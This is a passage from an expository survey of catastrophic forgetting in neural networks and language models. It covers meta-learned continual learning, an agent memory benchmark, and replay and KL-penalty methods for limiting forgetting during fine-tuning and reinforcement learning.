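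Spigler tested networks on 100 Omniglot tasks in a row and fitted an exponential curve to the forgetting. The curve's time constant is the number of further tasks after which above-chance accuracy on an old task has fallen to 37% of its initial value. It was 5.8 tasks for networks that had practised on single tasks, 13.4 for those that had practised on sequences of five, 27.8 for sequences of 20 and 48.8 for sequences of 50. According to the fitted curves, a network that had practised on single tasks keeps 3% of its above-chance accuracy after 20 more tasks, and one that had practised on sequences of 50 keeps 66%.

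### A network that rewrites its own weights

OML and sequence-based MAML both use gradient descent in the inner loop, so a person still has to choose its learning rate and number of steps. Automated Continual Learning (ACL), from Irie and colleagues, uses no gradient descent in the inner loop. Its network learns a task by reading labelled examples one after another, much as a language model reads text, and each example changes the network's own weight matrix. Researchers call this in-context learning.

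For each example, a layer with weight matrix W works as follows:

1. It multiplies W by the input u, which represents an image and its label. The result has four parts: an output o, a key k, a query q and a learning rate β.
2. It multiplies W by φ(q) to get a new value, v, and by φ(k) to get v̄, the value that W currently returns for this key. The function φ turns a list of numbers into positive ones that add up to 1.
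3. It updates the matrix by W ← W + σ(β) · (v − v̄) · φ(k)ᵀ, where σ squeezes the learning rate into the range from 0 to 1.
4. It moves on to the next example with the updated matrix.

The update moves the value stored under the key k part of the way towards v. Suppose one row of W is (0.2, 0.5), φ(k) is almost exactly (1, 0), the new value for that row is 0.8 and the learning rate is 0.5. The row becomes about (0.5, 0.5). The second entry barely changes, so what the matrix stored there survives. Learning a new task therefore overwrites what was stored for an old one only when the two tasks' examples produce similar keys.

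In the outer loop, ordinary gradient descent trains the matrix's starting value, W₀, together with the layers that process the images. W₀ determines which keys, values and learning rates each example will produce, so it amounts to a learning algorithm. After meta-training, the network learns new tasks without gradient descent or any settings for a person to tune. The matrix stays the same size however many examples the network reads, whereas a standard transformer, the usual design for language models, keeps a record of every example. The fixed size saves memory but can cause the network to forget.

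### Scoring every task at every boundary

Each practice sequence contains 15 images from each of five classes for task A, followed by the same for task B. The labels 1 to 5 go to the classes at random in every sequence, so the network can't memorise them and has to learn them from the examples. Let W_A be the matrix after reading task A's examples, and W_AB the matrix after reading both tasks. The loss is

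−log p(y_A | x_A; W_A) − log p(y_B | x_B; W_AB) − log p(y_A | x_A; W_AB)

where x is a test image from the task and y its correct label. The first term scores A after A, the second scores B after A and B, and the third scores A after A and B. The third is the old-task term.

These terms correspond to the entries on and below the diagonal of Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's accuracy matrix, so the outer loop trains directly on what researchers normally use to evaluate a finished network. There is one term after the first task, two after the second, and so on, which gives T(T + 1)/2 terms for T tasks. That is six terms for three tasks, 15 for five and 210 for 20. After task t, the loss contains one new-task term and t − 1 old-task terms, the same balance as in the joint loss.

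The extra terms add little computation, because each needs only one more pass through the network with a test image. Processing the sequences takes more, because twenty tasks of this size would add up to 1,500 images, and the outer loop's gradient has to pass back through all of them.

### Leaving out the old-task term

Irie and his co-authors tested whether the third term matters by meta-training the same network with and without it. They used Omniglot characters and Mini-ImageNet, a set of photographs in 100 classes. After the network had processed the Mini-ImageNet examples, its accuracy on Omniglot was 98.2% with the term and 22.9% without it, close to the 20% expected from guessing. The matrix therefore had room for both tasks, but the network retained both only when the loss included the third term.

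In one training run without the old-task term, the network first learned how to learn Omniglot tasks. Its loss on remembered Omniglot tasks also fell, although training wasn't minimising it. After about 3,000 steps, the network began to learn Mini-ImageNet tasks too, and from then on it remembered Omniglot less and less well. Irie et al. call this in-context catastrophic forgetting. They suggest that a learning algorithm that ignores its effect on earlier tasks is easier to find than one that preserves performance on them.

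Seeing a second task sometimes improved accuracy on the first. When the training loss included the old-task term, the network's accuracy on handwritten digits rose from 75.4% to 81.5% after it was also shown examples of CIFAR-10 photographs. For the network trained without that term, accuracy fell from 71.1% to 43.7%. Neither network had been trained on digits or CIFAR-10 beforehand.

### Results on Split-MNIST

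With no further training, the same two-task network scored 72.2% on the five tasks of Split-MNIST with shared labels, compared with 71.0% for distillation on new inputs. The researchers then continued meta-training on sequences of five Omniglot tasks. With 15 examples of each digit, the resulting network averaged 84.5% with shared labels and 84.3% when each task added new labels. Joint training comes close to 100% in both settings, while weight penalties and distillation stay below 25% when each task adds new labels.

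Each method had an advantage in this comparison. Joint training uses thousands of images of each digit, while the ACL network was given only 15. But the ACL network had already been trained on other handwritten characters, and the researchers chose which version to test by its accuracy on 5,000 held-out digit images. When they based the choice on CIFAR-10 photographs instead, accuracy with shared labels was 75.2%. Javed and White's published network, also meta-trained on Omniglot, reached 73.6% with shared labels after tuning of its learning rate and number of steps.

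### Similar tasks with the same labels

The old-task term helped much less when both tasks used photographs. After the network read tasks from FC100, a set of small photographs, and then from Mini-ImageNet, its accuracy on FC100 was 21.3% without the term and 46.2% with it. Forgetting accounts for only part of the low score, because photographs are hard for such a small network. It reached only 59% on five CIFAR-10 classes even when it learned nothing else.

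Confusion between the tasks probably explains some of the rest. Both tasks use the labels 1 to 5, and the network isn't told which task a test image comes from. A handwritten character can only come from Omniglot, so the network can rule out the photographs' classes. A photograph could come from either FC100 or Mini-ImageNet. If label 3 meant buses in one and wolves in the other, the network would have to sort ten kinds of photograph into five labels. Here too, similarity between tasks causes interference.

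A test on Omniglot fits this explanation. On five tasks of two characters each, accuracy was 92.3% when the tasks shared labels and 96.8% when each task had new labels, although guessing would score 50% with shared labels and 10% with new ones. New labels are usually much harder for hand-designed methods.

### Sequences longer than the practice

With shared labels, accuracy on Omniglot fell from 92.3% over five tasks to 82.0% over ten and 67.6% over 20. Guessing would score 50%. The network had trained on sequences of five tasks, and Irie and colleagues treat the drop as a general weakness of networks that process sequences, which often do badly on sequences longer than those in training. Shared labels may also contribute, because after 20 tasks each label covers 20 unrelated characters.

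Giving the network more examples can also hurt. A network meta-trained with five examples per class scored 74.6% on Split-MNIST with new labels when given five examples of each digit, but 65.5% when given 15. Meta-training on longer sequences, with the matrix carried over from one training batch to the next, might help. Irie and colleagues have not tried this, but Spigler's time constants suggest that longer sequences help, at least when the inner loop is gradient descent.

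A test with four datasets shows a second kind of failure. The researchers meta-trained a network on three-task sequences from Omniglot, Mini-ImageNet and FC100. The network then read four new tasks of five classes each, all with the same labels. The table gives percent accuracy, and random guessing would score 20%.

| Task, in order | Learned alone | Just after learning it in the sequence | After all four tasks |
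|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 0–4 | 89.7 | 89.7 | 78.9 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 55.3 | 52.9 | 49.2 |
| Digits 5–9 | 76.1 | 44.3 | 45.4 |
| Clothing | 59.2 | 30.1 | 30.1 |

The network, which was trained to remember, forgot little. Its accuracy on the first three tasks fell by an average of 4.5 points between learning each one and the end of the sequence. But it became too rigid to learn later tasks well. On the last three tasks, it scored on average 21 points lower just after learning each one in the sequence than when it learned that task alone.

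The paper does not isolate the cause. Unfamiliar images can't be the whole explanation, because the network learned clothing reasonably well when trained on it alone. The sequence was longer than any the network had practised on, so it had never had to learn a fourth task. All four tasks shared labels, and the steepest drop came when the digits 5–9 reused the labels of the digits 0–4. The loss may also favour early tasks, since with three tasks it counts the first one three times and the last one once.

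The old-task term probably contributes too. Two networks were trained on the same two-task sequences, one with the term and one without. When the digits 5–9 were the only task, the two learned them about equally well (63.0% with the term and 65.9% without). When the digits came third in a sequence, the network with the term reached 33.7% and the one without it 56.5%. Both did badly on clothing, which came fourth (31.2% and 36.1%), so the term is not the only cause.

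Irie and colleagues also tested their self-modifying layers on larger images. They put the layers on top of a fixed image network pretrained on ImageNet and used simplified versions of two standard benchmarks, with two classes per task. The layers did far worse than methods that adapt a pretrained network, even though those methods were tested on the full benchmarks. The network did poorly on some tasks even when it learned them alone, which suggests a more basic limit, that it had practised on too narrow a range of data. The learned algorithm is also hard to inspect. A network with only two self-modifying layers has 128 matrices that change as it reads, and the researchers could not extract a rule that people could reuse elsewhere.

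### Agents that learn from their own history

Large language models may acquire some of this skill without a special objective. Irie and colleagues think ordinary text could conceivably reward it already, because predicting the next word sometimes depends on several kinds of information from much earlier in the text. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested how well current agents, which use a language model to carry out tasks in many steps, learn from experience. The model's weights stay fixed, so the agent learns only by keeping a history or notes that the model rereads later.

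The benchmark has six tasks, each a long series of related problems. In one, the agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with cryptic column names, and scores higher if it needs fewer exploratory searches. After question 20 the database changes, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong. In another task, the agent plays 120 hands of poker against opponents with fixed habits.

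A strong model could do well on these without learning anything. To separate the two, Asawa and colleagues also ran each agent with no memory of earlier problems. The normalised gain is

(score with memory − score without memory) / (highest possible score − score without memory)

For example, if the maximum score is 1, an agent that scores 0.2 without memory and 0.4 with it has a gain of 25%. The table shows some of the results, averaged over the six tasks.

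| What the agent keeps | Model | Gain (%) | Cost per run ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4 | 30.4 |
| History, compressed when long (Claude Code) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9 | 38.6 |
| Automatically extracted memories (Mem0) | GPT-5.4 | 20.2 | 18.3 |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1 | 18.4 |
| Its own notes | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2 | 31.5 |
| A playbook updated after each problem (ACE) | GPT-5.4 | 8.6 | 62.8 |
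| Its own notes | GPT-5.4 | 7.8 | 14.3 |

The best system captured only a quarter of the available improvement. Keeping the full history did at least as well as the systems that manage their memory, but the margins of error are wide. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 and the full history had almost the same gain, and the confidence interval for the full history extended about nine points on either side. The models are from the first half of 2026, and newer ones may do better.

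The benchmark also splits the gain into stability and plasticity. The stability part comes from the first problem after each change in the environment, when the agent has only earlier experience to rely on, and the plasticity part comes from all the other problems. "Stability" here is closer to what continual-learning researchers call forward transfer, because it usually measures how much old experience helps in a new situation. It measures memory of an old situation only when that situation returns, as when two of the poker opponents come back later in the series.

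The stability part is also small by construction. In the database task, it contains two of the 40 problems, and one of those is the first question, when there is nothing to remember. Comparing systems on each part therefore makes more sense than comparing the two parts with each other.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its own notes had the most stable learning but adapted less well to new information. Agents that kept the full history, and Claude Code, adapted fastest. GPT-5.4 with the full history and the ACE playbook showed almost no stability, so their gains came from repeated problems of the same kind and partly disappeared when the environment changed.

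In one failure, an agent forecasting five years of furniture sales concluded from its previous score that it had overestimated sales of a bed frame in New York, so it forecast about 228 a year with no growth. When the score then fell slightly, from 0.945 to 0.936, the agent switched to a forecast that grew from 321 to 580. It gave the latest score far more weight than everything it had learned about sales in New York.

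Another agent made the opposite mistake. It had to estimate survival rates for 36 groups of patients from a series of medical studies, each recording only some of the relevant facts. In the fifteenth study, 28 of the groups depended on facts recorded in earlier studies but not in this one. The agent dismissed them as belonging to "a different study schema" and gave all 28 the same estimate. Asawa and colleagues class this as a plasticity failure, though it could equally count as a failure to use old knowledge. The benchmark has not yet been used to test systems that change their model's weights as they learn.

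## Must a language model forget in order to learn?

Fine-tuning, unlike an agent's note-taking, changes a language model's weights, and the model often loses some of its older abilities. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue that this loss is largely avoidable. They treat forgetting as a change in the model's predictions on old text. On this view, a model with enough capacity should be able to learn new text while its old predictions stay the same.

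### Penalising changed predictions

Marek and colleagues use the familiar objective L = L_new + λ · L_old. L_new is the ordinary next-token loss, which is minus the log of the probability that the model gives to each token that actually comes next. For L_old they use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old model and the one in training:

KL = E[log p_old(x) − log p_θ(x)]

Here p_old(x) and p_θ(x) are the probabilities that the frozen old model and the model in training give to a text x, and E averages over texts that the old model generates. The divergence is zero when the two models agree and grows as their predictions differ more.

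The first term in the brackets depends only on the frozen model, so training can't change it. The second, −log p_θ(x), is the ordinary next-token loss on text from the frozen model. Minimising that loss therefore minimises the KL divergence. A developer who has none of the original data can generate text with the frozen model, mix it with the new examples and train as usual.

The two versions differ in how noisy their gradients are. Suppose the old model gives two possible next tokens probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the model in training gives the same ones. The KL penalty compares the full probabilities, so its gradient is zero. Ordinary training uses only one sampled token and pushes that token's score up, by 0.3 if it is the likelier token and by 0.7 otherwise. These pushes cancel on average, since 0.7 · 0.3 = 0.3 · 0.7, but may not in a small batch.

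The equivalence also holds only if the old model generated the text. On text from another source, ordinary training teaches the model to imitate that source, while the KL penalty still only discourages changes to its predictions.

### From digit puzzles to Verilog

The first test used a language model with 2 million parameters and four tasks on three-digit numbers: addition, reversing digits, sorting digits and addition modulo 1,000. Before each new task, the researchers froze a copy of the model and sampled examples of the earlier tasks from it. The model forgot nothing when trained with these samples, but its accuracy on the earlier tasks collapsed without them. Four easy tasks are too few to show whether errors build up, as they can in generative replay.

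Next, Marek and colleagues pretrained a model with 205 million parameters on 30 billion tokens of educational web pages and fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematical text. With plain fine-tuning, the model learned the mathematics well but forgot some of the earlier text. With LoRA, a popular method that trains only a small set of added weights, it learned less and forgot more. It forgot least with the KL penalty, whether the old text was real or self-generated, and slightly more with ordinary training on old text. These runs used λ = 10, whereas counting every token of old and new text equally would have required λ = 3,000.

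In the third test, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had trained to follow instructions, on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. It isn't obvious how to sample from such models, because they can answer a user but may not write realistic user messages. The researchers gave the model only the marker that opens every document, and it produced the kinds of text found in pretraining data, such as the title of a clinical trial, a piece about Cinderella and some Python code.

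With the KL penalty on this text, the model learned Verilog and forgot almost nothing. The penalty worked equally well on the public training data of another model, OLMo 3, which stood in for Llama's unpublished data. Ordinary next-token training on the OLMo data caused more forgetting than no replay, probably because the model then had to learn a second new kind of text.

### Which behaviour does the replay protect?

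The Verilog experiment measured forgetting with three multiple-choice benchmarks of general and scientific knowledge, which can miss much of what a model forgets. In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) fine-tuned three instruction-following models of 3 to 4 billion parameters on 9,600 short questions and answers about new facts. Scores fell by an average of 0.4 points on MMLU, one of the benchmarks that Marek and colleagues used, but by 35 points on four benchmarks that require written answers. The typical response to an instruction-following question shrank from 190 words to 20. One fine-tuned model, asked for a letter in lowercase urging a friend to vote, replied with a single sentence that began with a capital letter.

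Shi and colleagues then compared several kinds of replay, including sampling from the opening marker. The table shows averages, in percentage points, over three models and two subjects. The overall loss covers MMLU and the four written benchmarks.

| Replay during fine-tuning | Gain on new facts | Average loss on old benchmarks | Change in instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.2 | 28.1 | −44.9 |
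| Text sampled from the opening marker, KL | 15.6 | 9.2 | −14.2 |
| A dataset's answers to general instructions | 15.7 | 7.5 | −7.4 |
| The model's own answers, ordinary training | 15.0 | 3.1 | −4.0 |
| The model's own answers, KL | 15.5 | 2.4 | −2.6 |

Sampling from the opening marker prevented two-thirds of the forgetting. Using answers to real instructions prevented more, because they protect the model where people use it. The last two rows support the derivation, since ordinary training on the model's own answers did almost as well as the KL penalty. The dataset's answers did worse with the same prompts and loss function as the row below.

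The replayed instructions covered mathematics, code and instruction following, which the benchmarks also test. Shi and colleagues didn't test abilities that were missing from the replay, such as refusing harmful requests. Developers who use self-generated replay therefore still have to decide what it needs to cover, as they would with a buffer.

### When the model is full

Replay can't help if the model has no capacity left. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that a language model stores 2 to 4 bits of information per parameter. At 20 training tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that minimizes training compute for a given quality, the model can store at least 0.1 bits per token. At 17,000 tokens per parameter, it can store about 0.0002 bits per token. Developers train some small models on as many as 60,000 tokens per parameter because small models are cheaper to run.

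To test the effect, the researchers pretrained one model with 6 million parameters on 100 billion tokens, or about 17,000 tokens per parameter, and another model on 20 tokens per parameter. They then trained both on Spanish, with a KL penalty on text each model had generated itself. The lightly trained model improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. The heavily trained model could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English, and changing λ only changed how much Spanish it gained and how much English it lost, as in the one-weight model.

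A lightly trained model has also learned less, so it has less to lose. To control for this, another comparison used models of different sizes, trained until they predicted the original text equally well, and the larger models forgot less. With a strong penalty, the small or heavily trained models often failed to reach the target loss on Spanish within 100 passes over the data. With a weak penalty, every model reached the target but forgot a great deal.

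Across a grid of model sizes and amounts of training, replaying old text with λ = 10 still reduced forgetting much more than using a larger model did.

### How much does the learning rate matter?

Marek and colleagues also pretrained 6-million-parameter models to the same loss on English and fine-tuned them to the same loss on Spanish, varying only the learning rates. A high rate in pretraining and a low one in fine-tuning gave the least forgetting, with or without replay. Once the fine-tuning rate was low enough, halving it again doubled the number of steps with no further benefit.

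A floor on forgetting is possible because smaller steps don't change the direction of the gradient, and that direction caused the damage in the two-weight model. Replay changes the direction, and in the Spanish experiment it allowed a high learning rate without the usual forgetting, so training reached its target sooner.

In larger models, the learning rate can decide whether forgetting looks serious. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B without replay. When the new task was choosing software tools, a run with a lower learning rate and smaller batches scored 1 point lower on that task than the best run did, but 9 points higher on old abilities.

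They then compared ordinary fine-tuning with self-distillation fine-tuning, in which the model writes its own answer and learns to match a copy of itself that has been given a worked solution. For each method, they chose the settings that maximised the gain on the new task minus the loss on nine older abilities. The table shows the gain and the loss in percentage points.

| New task | Gain, ordinary | Old-ability loss, ordinary | Gain, self-distillation | Old-ability loss, self-distillation |
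|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | 34.6 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Choosing tools | 28.5 | 2.7 | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| US bar exam questions | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |

On the first two tasks, ordinary fine-tuning learned a lot and forgot little. Choosing settings by the chemistry score alone would have gained another 2.2 points on chemistry but lost another 7.1 on old abilities. On the bar exam, a trade-off remained. When Joshi and colleagues allowed a loss of at most 3 points, ordinary fine-tuning gained only 7.3 points, while self-distillation gained 18.5.

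The developer has to test old abilities to find good settings. Joshi and colleagues found that neither the distance the weights moved nor the loss on the new task distinguished the runs that forgot badly from the others. A small amount of testing can be enough, though. Using three old benchmarks led to the same choices as using all nine, and a simple search tried four combinations of settings instead of 21. It found the best available combination for two tasks and came within 2.7 points of the best on the bar exam.

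### Do updates on the model's own outputs protect old behaviour?

Several research groups have argued that ordinary fine-tuning causes forgetting because it trains the model on answers from outside, while reinforcement learning and self-distillation train it on its own answers. Joshi and colleagues' results suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) analyses when this explanation should hold.

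They reduce the model to a mixture. It shows its old behaviour with probability β and a new one with probability 1 − β, and the goal is to keep a share α of the old. In the simplest case, the two behaviours never produce the same output and the model already has both exactly right. Ordinary training on new examples alone then has the loss

log(1 / (1 − β))

This is 0.69 at β = 0.5, 0.11 at β = 0.1 and zero at β = 0. Training can always lower the loss by dropping more of the old behaviour, even though the model could keep both.

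Updates on the model's own outputs instead minimise the KL divergence in the other direction, averaged over what the model itself produces. For a target that keeps the share α, the loss is

β · log(β/α) + (1 − β) · log((1 − β)/(1 − α))

With α = 0.5, this is 0.37 at β = 0.1 and zero at β = 0.5, so training restores the old share. If the behaviours overlap, training also pushes on the old behaviour, but the upper bound on that push shrinks roughly as exp(−δ²/8), where δ is the distance between the two behaviours in standard deviations. This exponential factor is 0.61 at δ = 2 and 0.01 at δ = 6.

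The protection depends on a target that includes the old behaviour. If training only maximises a reward that is higher for the new behaviour, β falls to zero even though every update uses the model's own outputs. A penalty for moving away from the old model prevents this only if it is strong enough. Self-distillation keeps whatever share of the old behaviour remains in the copy of the model that has the worked solution.

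In ordinary training, replaying old examples as a fraction r of the data makes β = r the best solution, which matches what Palma and colleagues proved for generative replay. When the model is updated on its own outputs, replay leaves the best solution unchanged but puts old behaviour in almost every batch. If β has fallen to 0.01, a batch of 64 outputs has a 53% chance of containing no old behaviour. Drawing a tenth of the batch from old examples cuts that chance to less than 0.1%, and reweighting the outputs corrects for the change in the mixture.

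This is pure theory, with no experiments on language models. The mixture also has no prompt, whereas a real model receives a question that usually indicates which behaviour is appropriate. Learning to answer chemistry questions therefore need not make it less likely to write a letter when someone asks for one. This may be why fine-tuning with carefully chosen settings can cause so little forgetting, even though the mixture's best solution is to forget everything.

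### Forgetting during reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can make a model forget even when the set of problems never changes. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) studied a common method in which the model attempts each problem several times and training makes the better-than-average attempts more likely. A problem contributes nothing to the update if its attempts all succeed or all fail, so the problems the model learns from depend on its current ability and vary throughout training.

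To isolate the effect, the researchers collected successful attempts from such runs and used them for ordinary fine-tuning, once in their original order and once shuffled. For each problem, they measured the attained gain, which is the best success rate so far minus the starting rate, and the unrecovered loss, which is the best rate minus the current one. If the success rate goes from 20% to 70% and then to 40%, the gain is 50 points, the loss is 30 and the net improvement is 20. The original order caused more unrecovered loss than the shuffled order in all six settings. In one coding test, the loss was 12.4 points in the original order and 4.3 when shuffled.

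Shuffling isn't possible during training because the later attempts don't exist yet. Shen and colleagues instead stored successful attempts and replayed them with a weight of 0.1, favouring problems the model had recently done badly on. The table shows unrecovered loss in points and the final success rate in percent.

| Task and model | Loss, standard | Loss, replay | Success, standard | Success, replay |
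|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles, Qwen2.5-3B | 5.7 | 2.4 | 93.4 | 96.6 |
| Letter arithmetic, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.2 | 1.7 | 31.8 | 58.6 |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-3B | 9.6 | 3.4 | 23.1 | 25.5 |
| Mathematics, Llama3.2-3B | 7.7 | 1.7 | 19.7 | 19.9 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 17.5 | 4.5 | 34.4 | 41.3 |
| Coding, Qwen3-1.7B | 7.9 | 4.1 | 63.0 | 65.2 |
| Coding, Qwen2.5-3B | 6.3 | 3.2 | 66.7 | 67.0 |
| Coding, Llama3.2-3B | 9.1 | 6.6 | 60.5 | 59.6 |

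Replay reduced the loss in seven of the eight settings. The exception, letter arithmetic, is misleading because the standard run largely stopped learning within 150 steps and so had little to lose. With replay, the model kept finding correct answers to learn from and nearly doubled its success rate.

Replay lowered the attained gain in six settings, and in the last row the gain fell by more than the loss did. Attained gain counts each problem's best moment, however brief, so part of this reduction may be peaks that wouldn't have lasted. Replay kept training stable at learning rates where standard training on mathematics collapsed. A penalty for moving away from the starting model did worse than replay on mathematics, partly because it can't protect skills that the model acquired during the run.

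### Do larger models forget less?

Most of Marek and colleagues' models had at most 46 million parameters. Their account of capacity predicts that larger models should forget less, at least if they have trained on the same amount of text. Evidence from fine-tuning larger models doesn't clearly support this:

- *RL's Razor* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on science questions. The trade-off between new and old performance was the same at every size.
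- *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) found that larger models forgot more. This contradicts an earlier study by Ramasesh and others, which found less forgetting in larger models.
- *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) lists another study in which forgetting grew with size.
- *CapTrack* (2026) found no consistent relation across most abilities, although smaller models did lose more of their ability to handle citations.

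Joshi and colleagues repeated their experiments with a 14-billion-parameter model. Some settings still caused severe forgetting, while others gave similar gains with almost none. The fixed trade-off reported in *RL's Razor* may therefore reflect the settings tried in that paper rather than a general law.

These results are easier to reconcile if most forgetting in fine-tuning isn't caused by a lack of capacity. In Shi and colleagues' tests, replay removed most of the damage and the models still learned as many new facts as they did without it, so they must have had room for both old and new knowledge. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay* likewise reports that combining a KL penalty with replay largely eliminated forgetting without harming performance on the new task. Fine-tuning often damages the way a model answers, and a larger model can pick up a habit of short answers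 as easily as a small one. Capacity may matter more when a model is learning a whole language than when it is learning a few thousand facts.

None of this evidence comes from the largest models. They may have more spare capacity, but some of their developers already use replay. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* describes fine-tuning an open model, Nemotron 3 Super, on a mixture that included conversations and step-by-step reasoning generated by the unmodified model, to protect those abilities. Shen and colleagues expect forgetting during reinforcement learning to persist at larger scales, because a bigger model's own attempts still determine what it learns from. They think extra capacity might make the forgetting less severe, but their resources limited them to testing models with at most 8 billion parameters.
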